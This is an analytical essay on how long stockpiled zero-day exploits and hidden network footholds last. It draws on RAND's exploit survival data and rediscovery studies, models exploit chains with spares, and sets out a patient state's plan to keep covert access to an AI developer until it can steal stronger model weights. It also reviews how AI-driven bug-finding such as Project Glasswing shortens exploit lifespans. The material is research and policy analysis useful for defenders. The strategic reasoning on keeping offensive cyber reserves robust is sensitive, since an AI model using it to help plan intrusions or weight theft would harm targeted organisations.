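# How long hidden cyber access and unused exploits last, and whether a state could save them for a later AI model

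## What a state holds in reserve, and why it can spoil

Intelligence services and militaries break into foreign computer networks to steal information, to sabotage equipment, or to be able to do either later. They rarely use everything they have at once. A service may know of a flaw in a widely used program and keep quiet about it, or it may leave a small hidden program idle on a machine inside a foreign power company. A reserve is anything of this sort that an attacker has obtained but is deliberately not using yet.

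Some reserves are large. The United States drew up a plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, to damage critical infrastructure across Iran if nuclear negotiations failed, but never carried it out. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces at ETH Zurich, described the plan on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*). More recently, the security company Recorded Future (2026) reported that states had set up lasting access in critical infrastructure networks.

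A state's hidden access and unused exploits may no longer work when it needs them. The software maker may fix the flaw, the power company may replace the machine, or a technician may notice the hidden program. Tanks in storage also age, but an enemy can disable a cyber reserve by installing a software update.

### From a flaw to a copied file

As a hypothetical but ordinary example, a state wants the design files of an engineering company whose staff connect from home through a remote-access gateway, a device that faces the open internet. A programming mistake in the gateway's software lets a specially built message run commands without a password. The state's researchers find the mistake, but the manufacturer does not know about it, so no fix exists. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, a name that RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the American research institute, explains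 as the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw.

To use the flaw, the researchers have to write an exploit, code that makes the system do something it should not allow. One exploit is often not enough, because it may give the intruder only an ordinary user's rights on the device. A second exploit might then raise those rights to an administrator's, and a third might open the file server. Together the three form an exploit chain, which fails if any one of them stops working.

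Once on the gateway, the attackers leave an implant, software that lets them return or issue commands. An implant is one kind of foothold, which means any working access inside the target's network. An administrator's password is another, and it leaves no foreign software to find. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) recounts how intruders spent months studying networks and stealing operators' credentials before they took down almost 60 substations in Ukraine in December 2015, cutting power to more than 230,000 people.

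In the invented case, the attackers move from the foothold to the file server, find the designs and send copies out. That completes a spy's job, but a saboteur would instead release a payload, the code that does the damage. Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery, so it can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has discovered.

Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, describes cyber capabilities as assemblages of technical and human components rather than exploits alone, though software flaws often provide the way in. Smeets goes further in the interview and ranks exploits as perhaps the least important component of a military cyber force, since most operations, especially military ones, use flaws that the vendor already knows about. He cites Rob Joyce, who once led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, for the view that knowing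 the adversary's network better than the adversary does matters most. Good knowledge of the network often makes a zero-day unnecessary. A state that wants to save a capability for later therefore has to preserve more than exploit code.

### Tools kept at home and access kept inside the target

The state in the example can stop at two points. It can write the exploit and store it on its own machines without using it against the engineering company. Or it can gain the foothold without stealing the designs. The stored exploit and the foothold are both reserves, but they are lost in quite different ways.

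An unused exploit leaves nothing at the target for a defender to find. It stops working when the flaw is gone, usually because the manufacturer fixes it, either on purpose or while rewriting the code for another reason. Often the manufacturer acts because someone else has found the same flaw, which is called rediscovery, and reported it. A single fix then protects every customer who installs it. The holder can also lose control of its own tools. Exploits that leaked from US intelligence were used in WannaCry, which North Korean state hackers released, and in NotPetya, which a Russian military unit released in 2017.

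A government may also choose to give up an exploit. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, President Bush called in 2008 for a process to handle such decisions, and a formal policy followed in 2010. The choice is hard because, as Smeets points out, the flaws that give access to the most systems are the most worth keeping, but keeping them secret also leaves the most people exposed.

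Access kept inside a target depends on what the owner does with the machine. In Recorded Future's 2017 essay *The 4th in the 5th*, the pseudonymous security researcher known as the grugq writes that anything attackers do after a break-in can lead to their discovery, including "doing nothing." But by the grugq's account, defenders' tools seldom end the access. More often the network changes without warning to the intruder. The owner may move a service to a new computer and the implant doesn't get copied across, or a network without monitoring may gain some. And if a security company publishes the traces that one implant leaves, every other copy of that implant could expose its operator.

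States break in early despite these risks mostly because getting in is slow. An article from CIRSD, the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, says that except against the worst-defended targets, nobody can launch a sophisticated attack within hours or even days unless they have already infiltrated the target. A foothold lets a state attack faster, but defenders may discover it. A state with enough resources will want both footholds and unused exploits, since an exploit held in reserve can restore a foothold that defenders have removed. The grugq's essay describes this as a cycle, in which the evicted attacker tries to break in again.

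### Smeets on why cyber weapons do not last

In *A Matter of Time*, a 2018 journal article, Smeets argues that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning that their ability to cause harm or damage is temporary. He thought scholars had badly neglected this fragility.

He begins with the life cycle of the weapon. The three sorts of exploit he distinguishes in the interview give a simple version of it, since they are also stages a single flaw can pass through. At first the vendor does not know of the flaw. Then the vendor knows but has not produced a patch. Finally a patch exists, but some administrators have not installed it. The exploit loses targets as the flaw passes through these stages, though it can stay useful against careless owners well into the last one. A transitory weapon can also last for years. RAND's researchers found an average of 6.9 years between a zero-day's private discovery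 and its public disclosure, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017).

Smeets then claims that cyber weapons differ from other weapons in this respect both in degree and in kind. The difference in degree is easy to accept, since armour and radar also make older arms obsolete, only more slowly. The difference in kind is the stronger claim, and perhaps the best support for it is the way cyber weapons stop working. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that one or a few simple defensive changes can often make an offensive tool useless, and that ordinary updates can do this unintentionally. A defender can therefore disable a cyber weapon without knowing it exists, and it is hard to think of a conventional weapon for which this is true.

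One objection is that this account covers a single tool and leaves out the organisation behind it. *Cyber Warfare* treats the weapon as one part of a system that includes the attacker's own servers, through which the attacker can update the weapon's modules even after placing them on target machines. Updates make the weapon less fragile, but only while the machine is still there and able to receive instructions, and a defender might notice each one. Lohn adds that attackers can rebuild lost capabilities quickly. The team that made an exploit or implant may therefore outlast it, and a state planning years ahead can try to preserve either the tool or the team.

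Smeets offers six propositions about why some cyber weapons last longer than others. They cover three technical factors (the type of vulnerability, the access and the payload) and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender. The cases used here to illustrate these factors come mostly from outside the article.

A flaw in a Microsoft product that opens computers all over the world is worth more to an attacker than a flaw in an obscure browser, but more people are also looking for flaws in Microsoft's products. How long access lasts depends on what the route relies on. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a route through an unpatched gateway stops working when somebody patches the gateway.

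How noticeable a cyberweapon is depends on its payload. When a group with links to the Iranian government wiped about 20,000 terminals at the oil company Saudi Aramco, it could expect the victim to notice. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges in a seemingly random pattern, so engineers took the failures for their own mistakes, and some lost their jobs. An attacker who takes such care, or has the resources to replace what it loses, will keep a working capability for longer. A defender who monitors the network and patches promptly will shorten that capability's life.

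Smeets argues that transitoriness favours great powers, changes states' incentives to cooperate on offensive cyber operations, and requires cyber programmes to be funded differently from conventional arms. The funding point helps explain the advantage to great powers, since a stock that keeps expiring needs constant spending, which large states can sustain more easily. He also suggests that transitoriness may explain why states have used cyber weapons so sparingly compared with their tools for espionage.

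### Losing a reserve by using it, and losing it by waiting

Using an exploit can make it useless, because the attack shows the victim what to fix. A cyber weapon can still work more than once, though some people conclude otherwise. Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what the target must do to stop it: detect the attack, find the flaw behind it, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then create and install a patch. If any of these steps fails, the weapon still works, at least for a while.

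Stuxnet kept working as long as the Iranians blamed themselves for the broken centrifuges. They learned the real cause only after researchers outside the country analysed the code. The discovery of Stuxnet also made similar attacks harder to hide. As Smeets remarks, Iranian engineers who see centrifuges break today will immediately suspect a cyberattack.

A reserve can also be lost without being used, through patches, rediscovery, or changes in the target's network. The simplest way to express this is a constant loss rate r, the yearly rate at which reserves of a given sort fail. The chance that a reserve still works after t years, called its survival probability, is then exp(-rt). If r is 0.1, the reserve has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting three years, and if r is 0.5, about 22 per cent. These rates are only illustrations, and holding r constant is a simplification. For example, the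 risk of losing an implant rises sharply in a summer when the target company replaces all its servers.

Fear of losing a weapon by using it gives a state reason to hold back, while fear of losing it by waiting creates what Lohn describes as pressure on attackers to use a capability before it stops working. Deciding when to use it can be treated as a mathematical problem.

### The patient attacker's plan

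A state that wants to steal an AI model needs to copy its weights only once. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model, given enough computing hardware, even after the developer has found and removed the intruder. So losing the access through use matters far less than it would to a spy who wants fresh documents every week, and the difficulty is keeping the access until the best time to use it. The attacker also has a reason to wait. Lohn notes that whoever has the most advanced AI may be only a few innovations away from seeing it become obsolete, which means that weights stolen today lose value as better models appear, and a later model may be worth far more. The grugq writes that economic spies want quick returns because they do not know what they will want next year, but an attacker after weights knows it will want the best model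 the developer has by then.

Such an attacker might break into an AI developer now, stay quiet for years and take the weights of a much stronger model when it arrives. For the plan to work, four conditions must hold:

1. The attacker gets into the developer's network.
2. It stays in, or keeps a way back for the case that it loses its place.
3. When the time comes, it can still reach the weights from the access it has.
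4. It can copy them out before anyone stops it.

The attacker needs all four conditions, so the chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier ones are met. If each probability is 70 per cent, the plan would succeed about one time in four. The plan also has to hit a particular target at a particular time, which Smeets considers hard. He compares this with theft from cars. Anyone with a hammer can snatch a handbag from some parked car on a dark street, but taking one from a specific car at two in the afternoon requires a whole organisation.

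Keeping hidden access to a developer's systems does not guarantee that an attacker can reach the model weights. An implant on an employee's laptop may survive for years, but the developer may meanwhile move its models to separate machines that no laptop can contact.

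## How long an unused exploit lasts

A state that fears losing its access to a network can keep its exploits unused and break in only when the target has something worth taking. The exploits have to keep working until then, and their lifespans vary widely. Of the 127 exploits whose histories RAND could follow, 26 became public within a year of their discovery, while one was still secret after ten years.

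### How an exploit stops working in storage

The software's maker may find the flaw itself. Large companies employ people to attack their own products and run programs called fuzzers, which feed a product junk data until it crashes. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Google's own staff and tools filed slightly more than half of them.

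Outsiders find many of the rest, and makers often pay them a reward, known as a bug bounty, for reporting them. Several people can find the same flaw at nearly the same time. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. A rival state that finds a flaw and keeps it secret does less harm to the exploit's holder than someone who reports it, because the exploit still works except on computers the rival protects to defend itself.

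Exploit developers told RAND that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers rewrote the code for other reasons, and that independent discovery was a less common cause. RAND's records show the opposite pattern, with 21 exploits lost to rewriting and 75 to outsiders who made the flaw public. But RAND's analysts seldom had permission to try the exploits on current software, so they mostly had to search the public record, which would tend to miss flaws that were removed without public notice.

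A new defence can block a technique without removing the flaw. Many exploits work by writing more data into a part of memory than it can hold. Before 2007, according to RAND, exploit developers mostly did this to the stack, a simple, orderly region. Security vendors then added protections for the stack, such as randomising the layout of memory so that attackers can't predict where things are. Developers moved to the heap, which is messier, until defences there began to catch up around 2010. Changes to software can also help the attacker. One flaw in RAND's data was useless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when a 64-bit version came out, and it then lasted more than five years.

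Finally, somebody may steal the exploit. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, but WannaCry still used EternalBlue to spread around the world on 12 May, and NotPetya used it on 27 June. Unlike the other losses, a theft of this kind can expose a large part of a stock in one day.

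### A patch works only where somebody installs it

The flaw that EternalBlue exploited stopped being secret on 14 March, when the patch came out. The exploit still worked in May against WannaCry's victims, who had not installed the patch in the 59 days before the attack. Conficker, another Windows worm, is a more extreme case. RAND cites research that found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the worm was discovered and a patch came out.

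Some owners cannot easily update their software. Operators of industrial control systems, for example, often have to keep old versions running. RAND also found 13 exploits for products that their makers no longer maintained. It calls these exploits immortal because no patch will ever come.

The holder also gains some time before the patch, since makers take time to fix a reported flaw. Atefi and colleagues found that fixes reached releases meant for ordinary users an average of 81 days after the first report for Chromium and 74 days for Firefox. A browser exploit may therefore keep working for two or three months after somebody else reports the flaw, and then until the target updates. The patch also hurts the holder because other attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Against a target that installs updates promptly, the holder should treat the patch's release as the end of the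 exploit's useful life.

### What RAND measured

Most public knowledge of how long secret exploits last comes from RAND's 2017 study. Its data came from a private research group that RAND gave the cover name BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so RAND treated its stock of exploits as a stand-in for a capable state's. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, after about 20 to 30 were removed for operational secrecy.

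Three analysts searched the group's code and notes to find out when its researchers had first found each flaw and judged it worth exploiting. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw looking for any sign that an outsider had made it public. The status of the 207 exploits as of March 2016 was as follows.

| State of the exploit | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaw still secret, in a product the maker maintains | 66 |
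| Flaw still secret, in a product the maker has abandoned | 13 |
| An outsider found the flaw, and a patch or security notice followed | 69 |
| An outsider mentioned the flaw in public, with no security notice | 6 |
| BUSBY published the flaw itself | 8 |
| Rewriting had removed the flaw from current versions | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

RAND used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each exploit for as long as the researchers could observe it, even if the exploit was still secret when the observation ended. Averaging only the lifetimes of exploits that had already become public would give too low a figure, because it would leave out the ones that were still secret.

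RAND applied the method to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret in a maintained product or made public by an outsider. Of these, 63 had become public and 64 had not. In the first year of life, 26 of the 127 became public, and the study ended before another 5 were a year old. That put the share surviving one year at 79 per cent. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 96 became public, which brought the share down to 71 per cent. The calculation continued in the same way for later years.

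A quarter of the exploits had become public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. Some were not yet public, so RAND estimated the mean by fitting a curve with a constant loss rate. The best fit was a rate of 0.145 a year, which gives a mean life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years.

RAND's 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean lifespan is 5.39 to 8.84 years. In places its report mistakenly describes this as the range within which any given exploit is likely to last. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average, but individual exploits vary far more widely, so the quartiles are a better guide to how long one is likely to last.

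The mean also measures how long an exploit stays secret, which is not quite the same as how long it stays useful. RAND left out the 21 exploits lost when code was rewritten, although they no longer work against an up-to-date target. Counting all of them would increase the losses from 63 to 84, which would raise the loss rate by at most a third and lower the mean to no less than about 5.2 years. For a target that runs abandoned software, the mean is too low, because RAND also left out the immortal exploits.

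RAND compared exploits by type of flaw, platform, open or closed source code, and class of exploit, and found no statistically significant differences in how long they lasted. Exploits for Linux had an estimated mean life of 8.62 years, against 6.36 for Windows, but both estimates were too uncertain to draw a conclusion from 127 cases. A former manager of exploit developers gave RAND a rule of thumb that a flaw lasts longest if it belongs to a class that other researchers have already searched for thoroughly.

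Buying exploits may be a poor way to build a long-term reserve. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and those that became public lasted about 1.4 years on average. That sample is very small, but sellers also have little reason to care how long their exploits last. One team told RAND that it preferred its exploits to expire after 18 months so that customers would come back for new ones, and that customers seemed content with 12 months.

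### Why the mean life and the rediscovery rate differ

RAND also reported that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stock of exploits in a year, which does not seem to fit its figure for mean life. A loss of 5.7 per cent a year would imply a mean life of more than 17 years, two and a half times RAND's figure of 6.9 years. A mean life of 6.9 years implies that a holder loses about 13.5 per cent of its exploits each year.

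This is because the mean life is measured from each exploit's discovery, while the rediscovery rate is the share of a whole stock, old and new exploits together, that an outsider exposes in a given period. To calculate the rate, RAND divided the 14 years into 365-day periods, worked out the share of the stock that had become public in each one, and removed those exploits before moving to the next. The median share was 5.76 per cent. It was 0.87 per cent with 90-day periods and 40 per cent with all 14 years as a single period.

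Several features of this method lower the rate. The stock included exploits that the survival analysis had left out, such as those for abandoned products, those lost to rewriting and those of uncertain status. These made up roughly two-fifths of the stock in a typical year, and few of them were likely to be newly disclosed. Over time, the stock also filled with old exploits that had already survived their most dangerous period. A median also doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were, which matters because losses are uneven. A few quarters have much higher losses than the rest, so four typical 90-day periods at 0.87 per cent add up to only 3.5 per cent, well short of the 5.76 per cent for a typical year.

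Neither figure covers cases where a rival state finds the flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about this kind of rediscovery. The gap is serious for anyone deciding whether a government should keep a flaw secret. It matters less to a holder who only wants to know whether an exploit will still work, because public disclosure is what usually brings a patch.

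### The dispute over how often others find the same flaw

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's rediscovery rate was too low. Instead of one group's secret stock, they used software makers' records of reported flaws and calculated the share that a different party had also reported. Their revised paper covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent. It was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL, which contributed only 57 flaws.

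The first version, published in July 2017, gave higher figures. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, reported its finding that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were rediscovered within a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. The team had trusted the label "duplicate" in Chromium's records, but Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. After the team checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and filtered the Firefox ones again, both rates fell by about three percentage points. The team also removed an estimate that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

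The corrected figures are still far higher than RAND's. Within three months of the first report, another party had also reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws, while RAND's figure for 90 days was below 1 per cent. Herr and colleagues, whose own data are public, fairly object that RAND's dataset is small and secret, so nobody can check it.

RAND's sample, however, is much closer to what a state would hold. A maker's records contain only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so they lie where bug hunters look, while a state's reserve consists of flaws that nobody has reported yet. RAND suggests that people who look for flaws to exploit use different methods from bug hunters and find different things, and one researcher told it, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." Herr and colleagues themselves say that they cannot make a strong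 claim about intelligence agencies' stocks. They note that, of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, somebody had already discovered one in use and its maker had patched it, but they warn against reading much into this because nobody knows how much of the agency's stock leaked.

Atefi and colleagues later repeated this kind of count with many more reports, running to September 2022. They found that, in releases for ordinary users, other people had rediscovered 8.63 per cent of Chromium flaws and 9.27 per cent of Firefox flaws at least once. These figures are somewhat lower than those of Herr and colleagues, but not strictly comparable, because Atefi's team included flaws of every severity. They also found that attackers exploit different types of flaws from those that bug hunters and internal teams report, which supports RAND's explanation for the low overlap.

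All the counts from makers' records cover only the weeks or months before a patch, because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60 per cent of Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Patches must explain some of the drop after that, so a flaw that stayed open for a full year would probably have a higher chance of rediscovery than these counts suggest.

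The disagreement matters less for planning than the headline numbers suggest. A holder that assumes it loses 12.7 per cent of its stock each year gets nearly the same forecast as one that uses RAND's mean life, which implies an annual loss of 13.5 per cent. Only the Android figure, a loss of 21.9 per cent a year, changes the forecast much, since it would mean a mean life of about four years.

The data in all of these studies also end before AI systems became useful for finding flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (May 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 found the specific known flaw it was looking for in 5 of 18 attempts. Developers have released stronger models since.

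### One exploit, a chain, and a chain with spares

If the loss rate is constant, the chance that an exploit survives t years is exp(-t/6.9). The chance is 87 per cent for one year, 65 per cent for three years and 48 per cent for five. A state with a single exploit can therefore wait three years and have a fair chance that it still works.

A chain of exploits is much less likely to last than a single exploit. If each of four exploits has a 65 per cent chance of lasting three years, the chance that all four do is 0.65 to the fourth power, or about 18 per cent. Over five years it is about 6 per cent. These figures are uncertain because RAND's mean is. The three-year chance for the chain is 11 per cent at the low end of RAND's interval, 5.39 years, and 26 per cent at the high end, 8.84 years.

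Spares greatly improve these odds. Suppose the state holds five interchangeable exploits for each of the four steps. A step fails only if all five are lost. Each exploit has a 35 per cent chance of being lost within three years, so the chance of losing all five is 0.35 to the fifth power, about half of 1 per cent. The chance that every step still has a working exploit after three years is about 98 per cent.

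| Exploits held for each of four steps | Chain still works after three years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 98% |

Five exploits for each step makes 20, well within a large state's reach. RAND put the labour cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit at about $30,000, or $600,000 for 20. That estimate leaves out failed searches and equipment. In 2017, most exploits on the market that serves governments sold for $50,000 to $100,000. Even at several times these prices, money would not be the main obstacle.

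The calculation makes two assumptions that aren't quite true. One is that exploits are lost at a constant rate. RAND considered the rate close enough to constant to justify the fitted curve, but its data show exploits disappearing faster at the start.

| Years since discovery | Surviving, constant loss rate | Surviving, RAND's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
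| 5 | 48% | 50% |
| 8 | 31% | 33% |

Of RAND's 127 exploits, 26 were lost in the first year, compared with about 17 expected at a constant rate. The implied loss rate is about 0.24 in the first year and about 0.11 a year over the next four. The rate probably falls because any collection of flaws contains some easy ones, which other people soon find, leaving flaws that are harder to find on average. The cluster of rediscoveries in the first month of Herr and colleagues' data fits this explanation.

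A holder can benefit from this pattern by letting its stock age. In RAND's data, a newly found exploit had a 63 per cent chance of lasting three years, while one that had survived its first year had a 73 per cent chance of lasting three more. For a chain of four exploits without spares, the chance that all four last three years is 16 per cent if they are new and 29 per cent if they have each survived a year.

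The other assumption is independence, meaning that losing one exploit makes losing another no more likely. This is the weaker of the two, especially for spares. Five exploits for the same step will often attack the same program, and all of them stop working if the target stops using that program or the maker rewrites it. Researchers also flock to any area where somebody has just found a flaw. RAND gives the example of flaws in how computers handle fonts. After attackers were found using one, so many people searched for others that they nearly eliminated the class. BUSBY had 24 exploits close to a flaw that somebody else had disclosed, and 13 of them were dead by 2016, although 9 were still secret.

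Suppose that each step also carries a 10 per cent chance, over three years, of an event that removes all five of its exploits at once. This figure is invented but does not seem too high. The chance that the whole chain survives then drops from 98 per cent to 64 per cent, and buying more spares of the same kind hardly improves it. The state would do better to collect exploits for different programs that give the same access. Even then, a theft like the one behind the Shadow Brokers leak might expose the exploits for every step at once.

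RAND's method also creates an error in the other direction. Some of the exploits it counted combined several flaws, and it declared such an exploit dead when any one of those flaws became public, even though the developer might have been able to replace it. A single flaw may therefore last somewhat longer than 6.9 years, and the chain of four may have a somewhat better than 18 per cent chance of surviving.

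A state can also replace the exploits it loses. RAND found that, once researchers have a suitable flaw, the median time to a working exploit is 22 days. Seventy-one per cent took a month or less, though one took 955 days. Developers told RAND that finding the flaw usually takes about another month. If a team can replace any lost exploit in about 52 days, and starts as soon as it fails, each exploit in a chain is unavailable only about 2 per cent of the time. A chain of four with no spares would then be ready about 92 per cent of the time.

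This depends on the state noticing each loss and on there being another flaw to find. Losses are easy to notice when the maker publishes a patch, but harder when a rewrite quietly removes the flaw. RAND's developers said they would typically search a product two or three times, over a total of at most three months, before putting it aside, so some searches fail.

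## What AI bug-finding does to hidden exploits

RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years dates from a time when only people and fuzzers looked for software flaws. In 2026 many large software makers began to search their own code with AI models, which can read far more of it than people can. Any flaw a model finds may be one a state has been keeping secret.

### Sparse search and dense search

Skilled people can read only a small part of the world's code, and attackers and defenders read different parts, so they seldom find the same flaw. This sparse search favours whoever is hoarding flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 serious flaws, all equally easy to find, and a state and the program's maker each find 30 on their own. The two lists will have about one flaw in common, since 3 per cent of 30 is 0.9, leaving the state with about 29 that the maker hasn't found.

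Suppose that AI models read the whole program for the maker and find 750 of the 1,000 flaws. The state should expect to lose 22 or 23 of its 30. On average, the share of its flaws that it keeps equals the share of all flaws that the maker misses. When the maker finds only 3 per cent of all flaws, doubling its effort lowers the state's share from 97 to 94 per cent, which the state would hardly notice. Searching hurts the state badly only when it is dense, meaning that the maker finds most of the flaws.

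Fuzzers have never searched most code thoroughly, because somebody has to write a test program for each piece of code a fuzzer tests, and few projects have the staff to do this for all their code. Attackers can also find out which parts of an open-source project its fuzzers reach, and look for bugs elsewhere. An AI model needs much less preparation, and anyone can use it to search any source code they have.

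In real searches, the overlap can be larger or smaller than in the example. The maker will find fewer of the flaws the state has found if the state looks where the maker doesn't, and more if the two use similar models. A state that found its flaws by running a model on a program should expect to lose nearly all of them when the maker runs the same model.

Dense search could also cause a state with five exploits against the same program to lose most of them at once. A bug hunter who reports one flaw ends one exploit, but a scan can produce hundreds of reports in a few weeks, and the maker may fix them all in a release or two.

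### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In early 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

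On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It did not release the model to the public, because attackers could have used it to find flaws and write exploits, but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could fix their code first. Anthropic's update on this programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the first month's results. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

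Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the programme's total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws.

Anthropic also ran its models on more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw they found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and pass off a fake site as a bank's. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes an earlier search, which found bugs that had survived decades of expert review.

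In RAND's data, exploits that had survived a year were safer than new ones, but anyone keeping a reserve can rely on that advantage only if the people and tools searching for flaws stay much the same. A model that reads code nobody had read before can find a 20-year-old flaw as easily as a new one.

Nobody has yet dealt with most of the flaws in open-source code. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed these totals for flaws of every severity on 2 November.

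| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported a flaw to the project's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages don't form a strict sequence. It says human review limits the pace.

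### How serious and how new the findings are

AI models overrate the severity of some of the flaws they find. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by an employee of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In Anthropic's own check in May, reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were severe. If the same share held for all 6,202 flaws with those ratings in Anthropic's open-source scan at the time, nearly 3,900 would still be severe.

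The security writer Bruce Schneier also distrusts the figures, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers have patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk, but this leaves outsiders unable to check most of the total.

The totals may overstate how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills. On an index of about fifteen exploit-writing tests, Epoch found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, Epoch had to rely on partners' reports. In April, 21 notable organisations published 142 per cent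 more high and critical flaws than the 2025 level, and in May they published 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use of its models, so part of the rise may come from more spending on the search. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

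The main evidence for this comes from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Their code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and they had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. The model reported five suspected flaws. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security effect, and one was a real security flaw, which Epoch describes as low in severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools.

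For someone holding a secret exploit, it makes no difference which model finds the flaw. The curl test counts against the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in bug-finding, but it fits the argument about dense search, because it suggests that after enough scanning there is little left for the next scanner to find. However, curl is only one program, and an unusually well-maintained one. It may also have had more flaws left than the test suggested. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports that a later Anthropic scanner made about curl. The project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, which leaves up to 15 that may be real.

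There are also early signs that different searchers are now finding the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, which VulnCheck described in June, the security startup AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. By November the ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates, about 23 per cent of the 7,349 with a public entry, up from two in September. That would be a very high rate of rediscovery if outsiders had found every duplicate, but Anthropic's own scans may have found some of the flaws twice. Herr and Schneier had to correct their 2017 figures because they had trusted a similar "duplicate" label.

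### What attackers exploited in 2026

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers used flaws discovered with AI help about as often as flaws in general in the first half of the year. Of 1,061 published flaws found with AI help, 14 (1.3 per cent) were on VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers have used, compared with 1.4 per cent of all flaws. One might expect a higher rate if AI were exposing the flaws that attackers want most. The number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10 per cent.

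Fourteen is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. The comparison is also biased towards a lower rate for the AI-found flaws, because most of them had been public for only a few months, while VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent includes old flaws that attackers first used in 2026.

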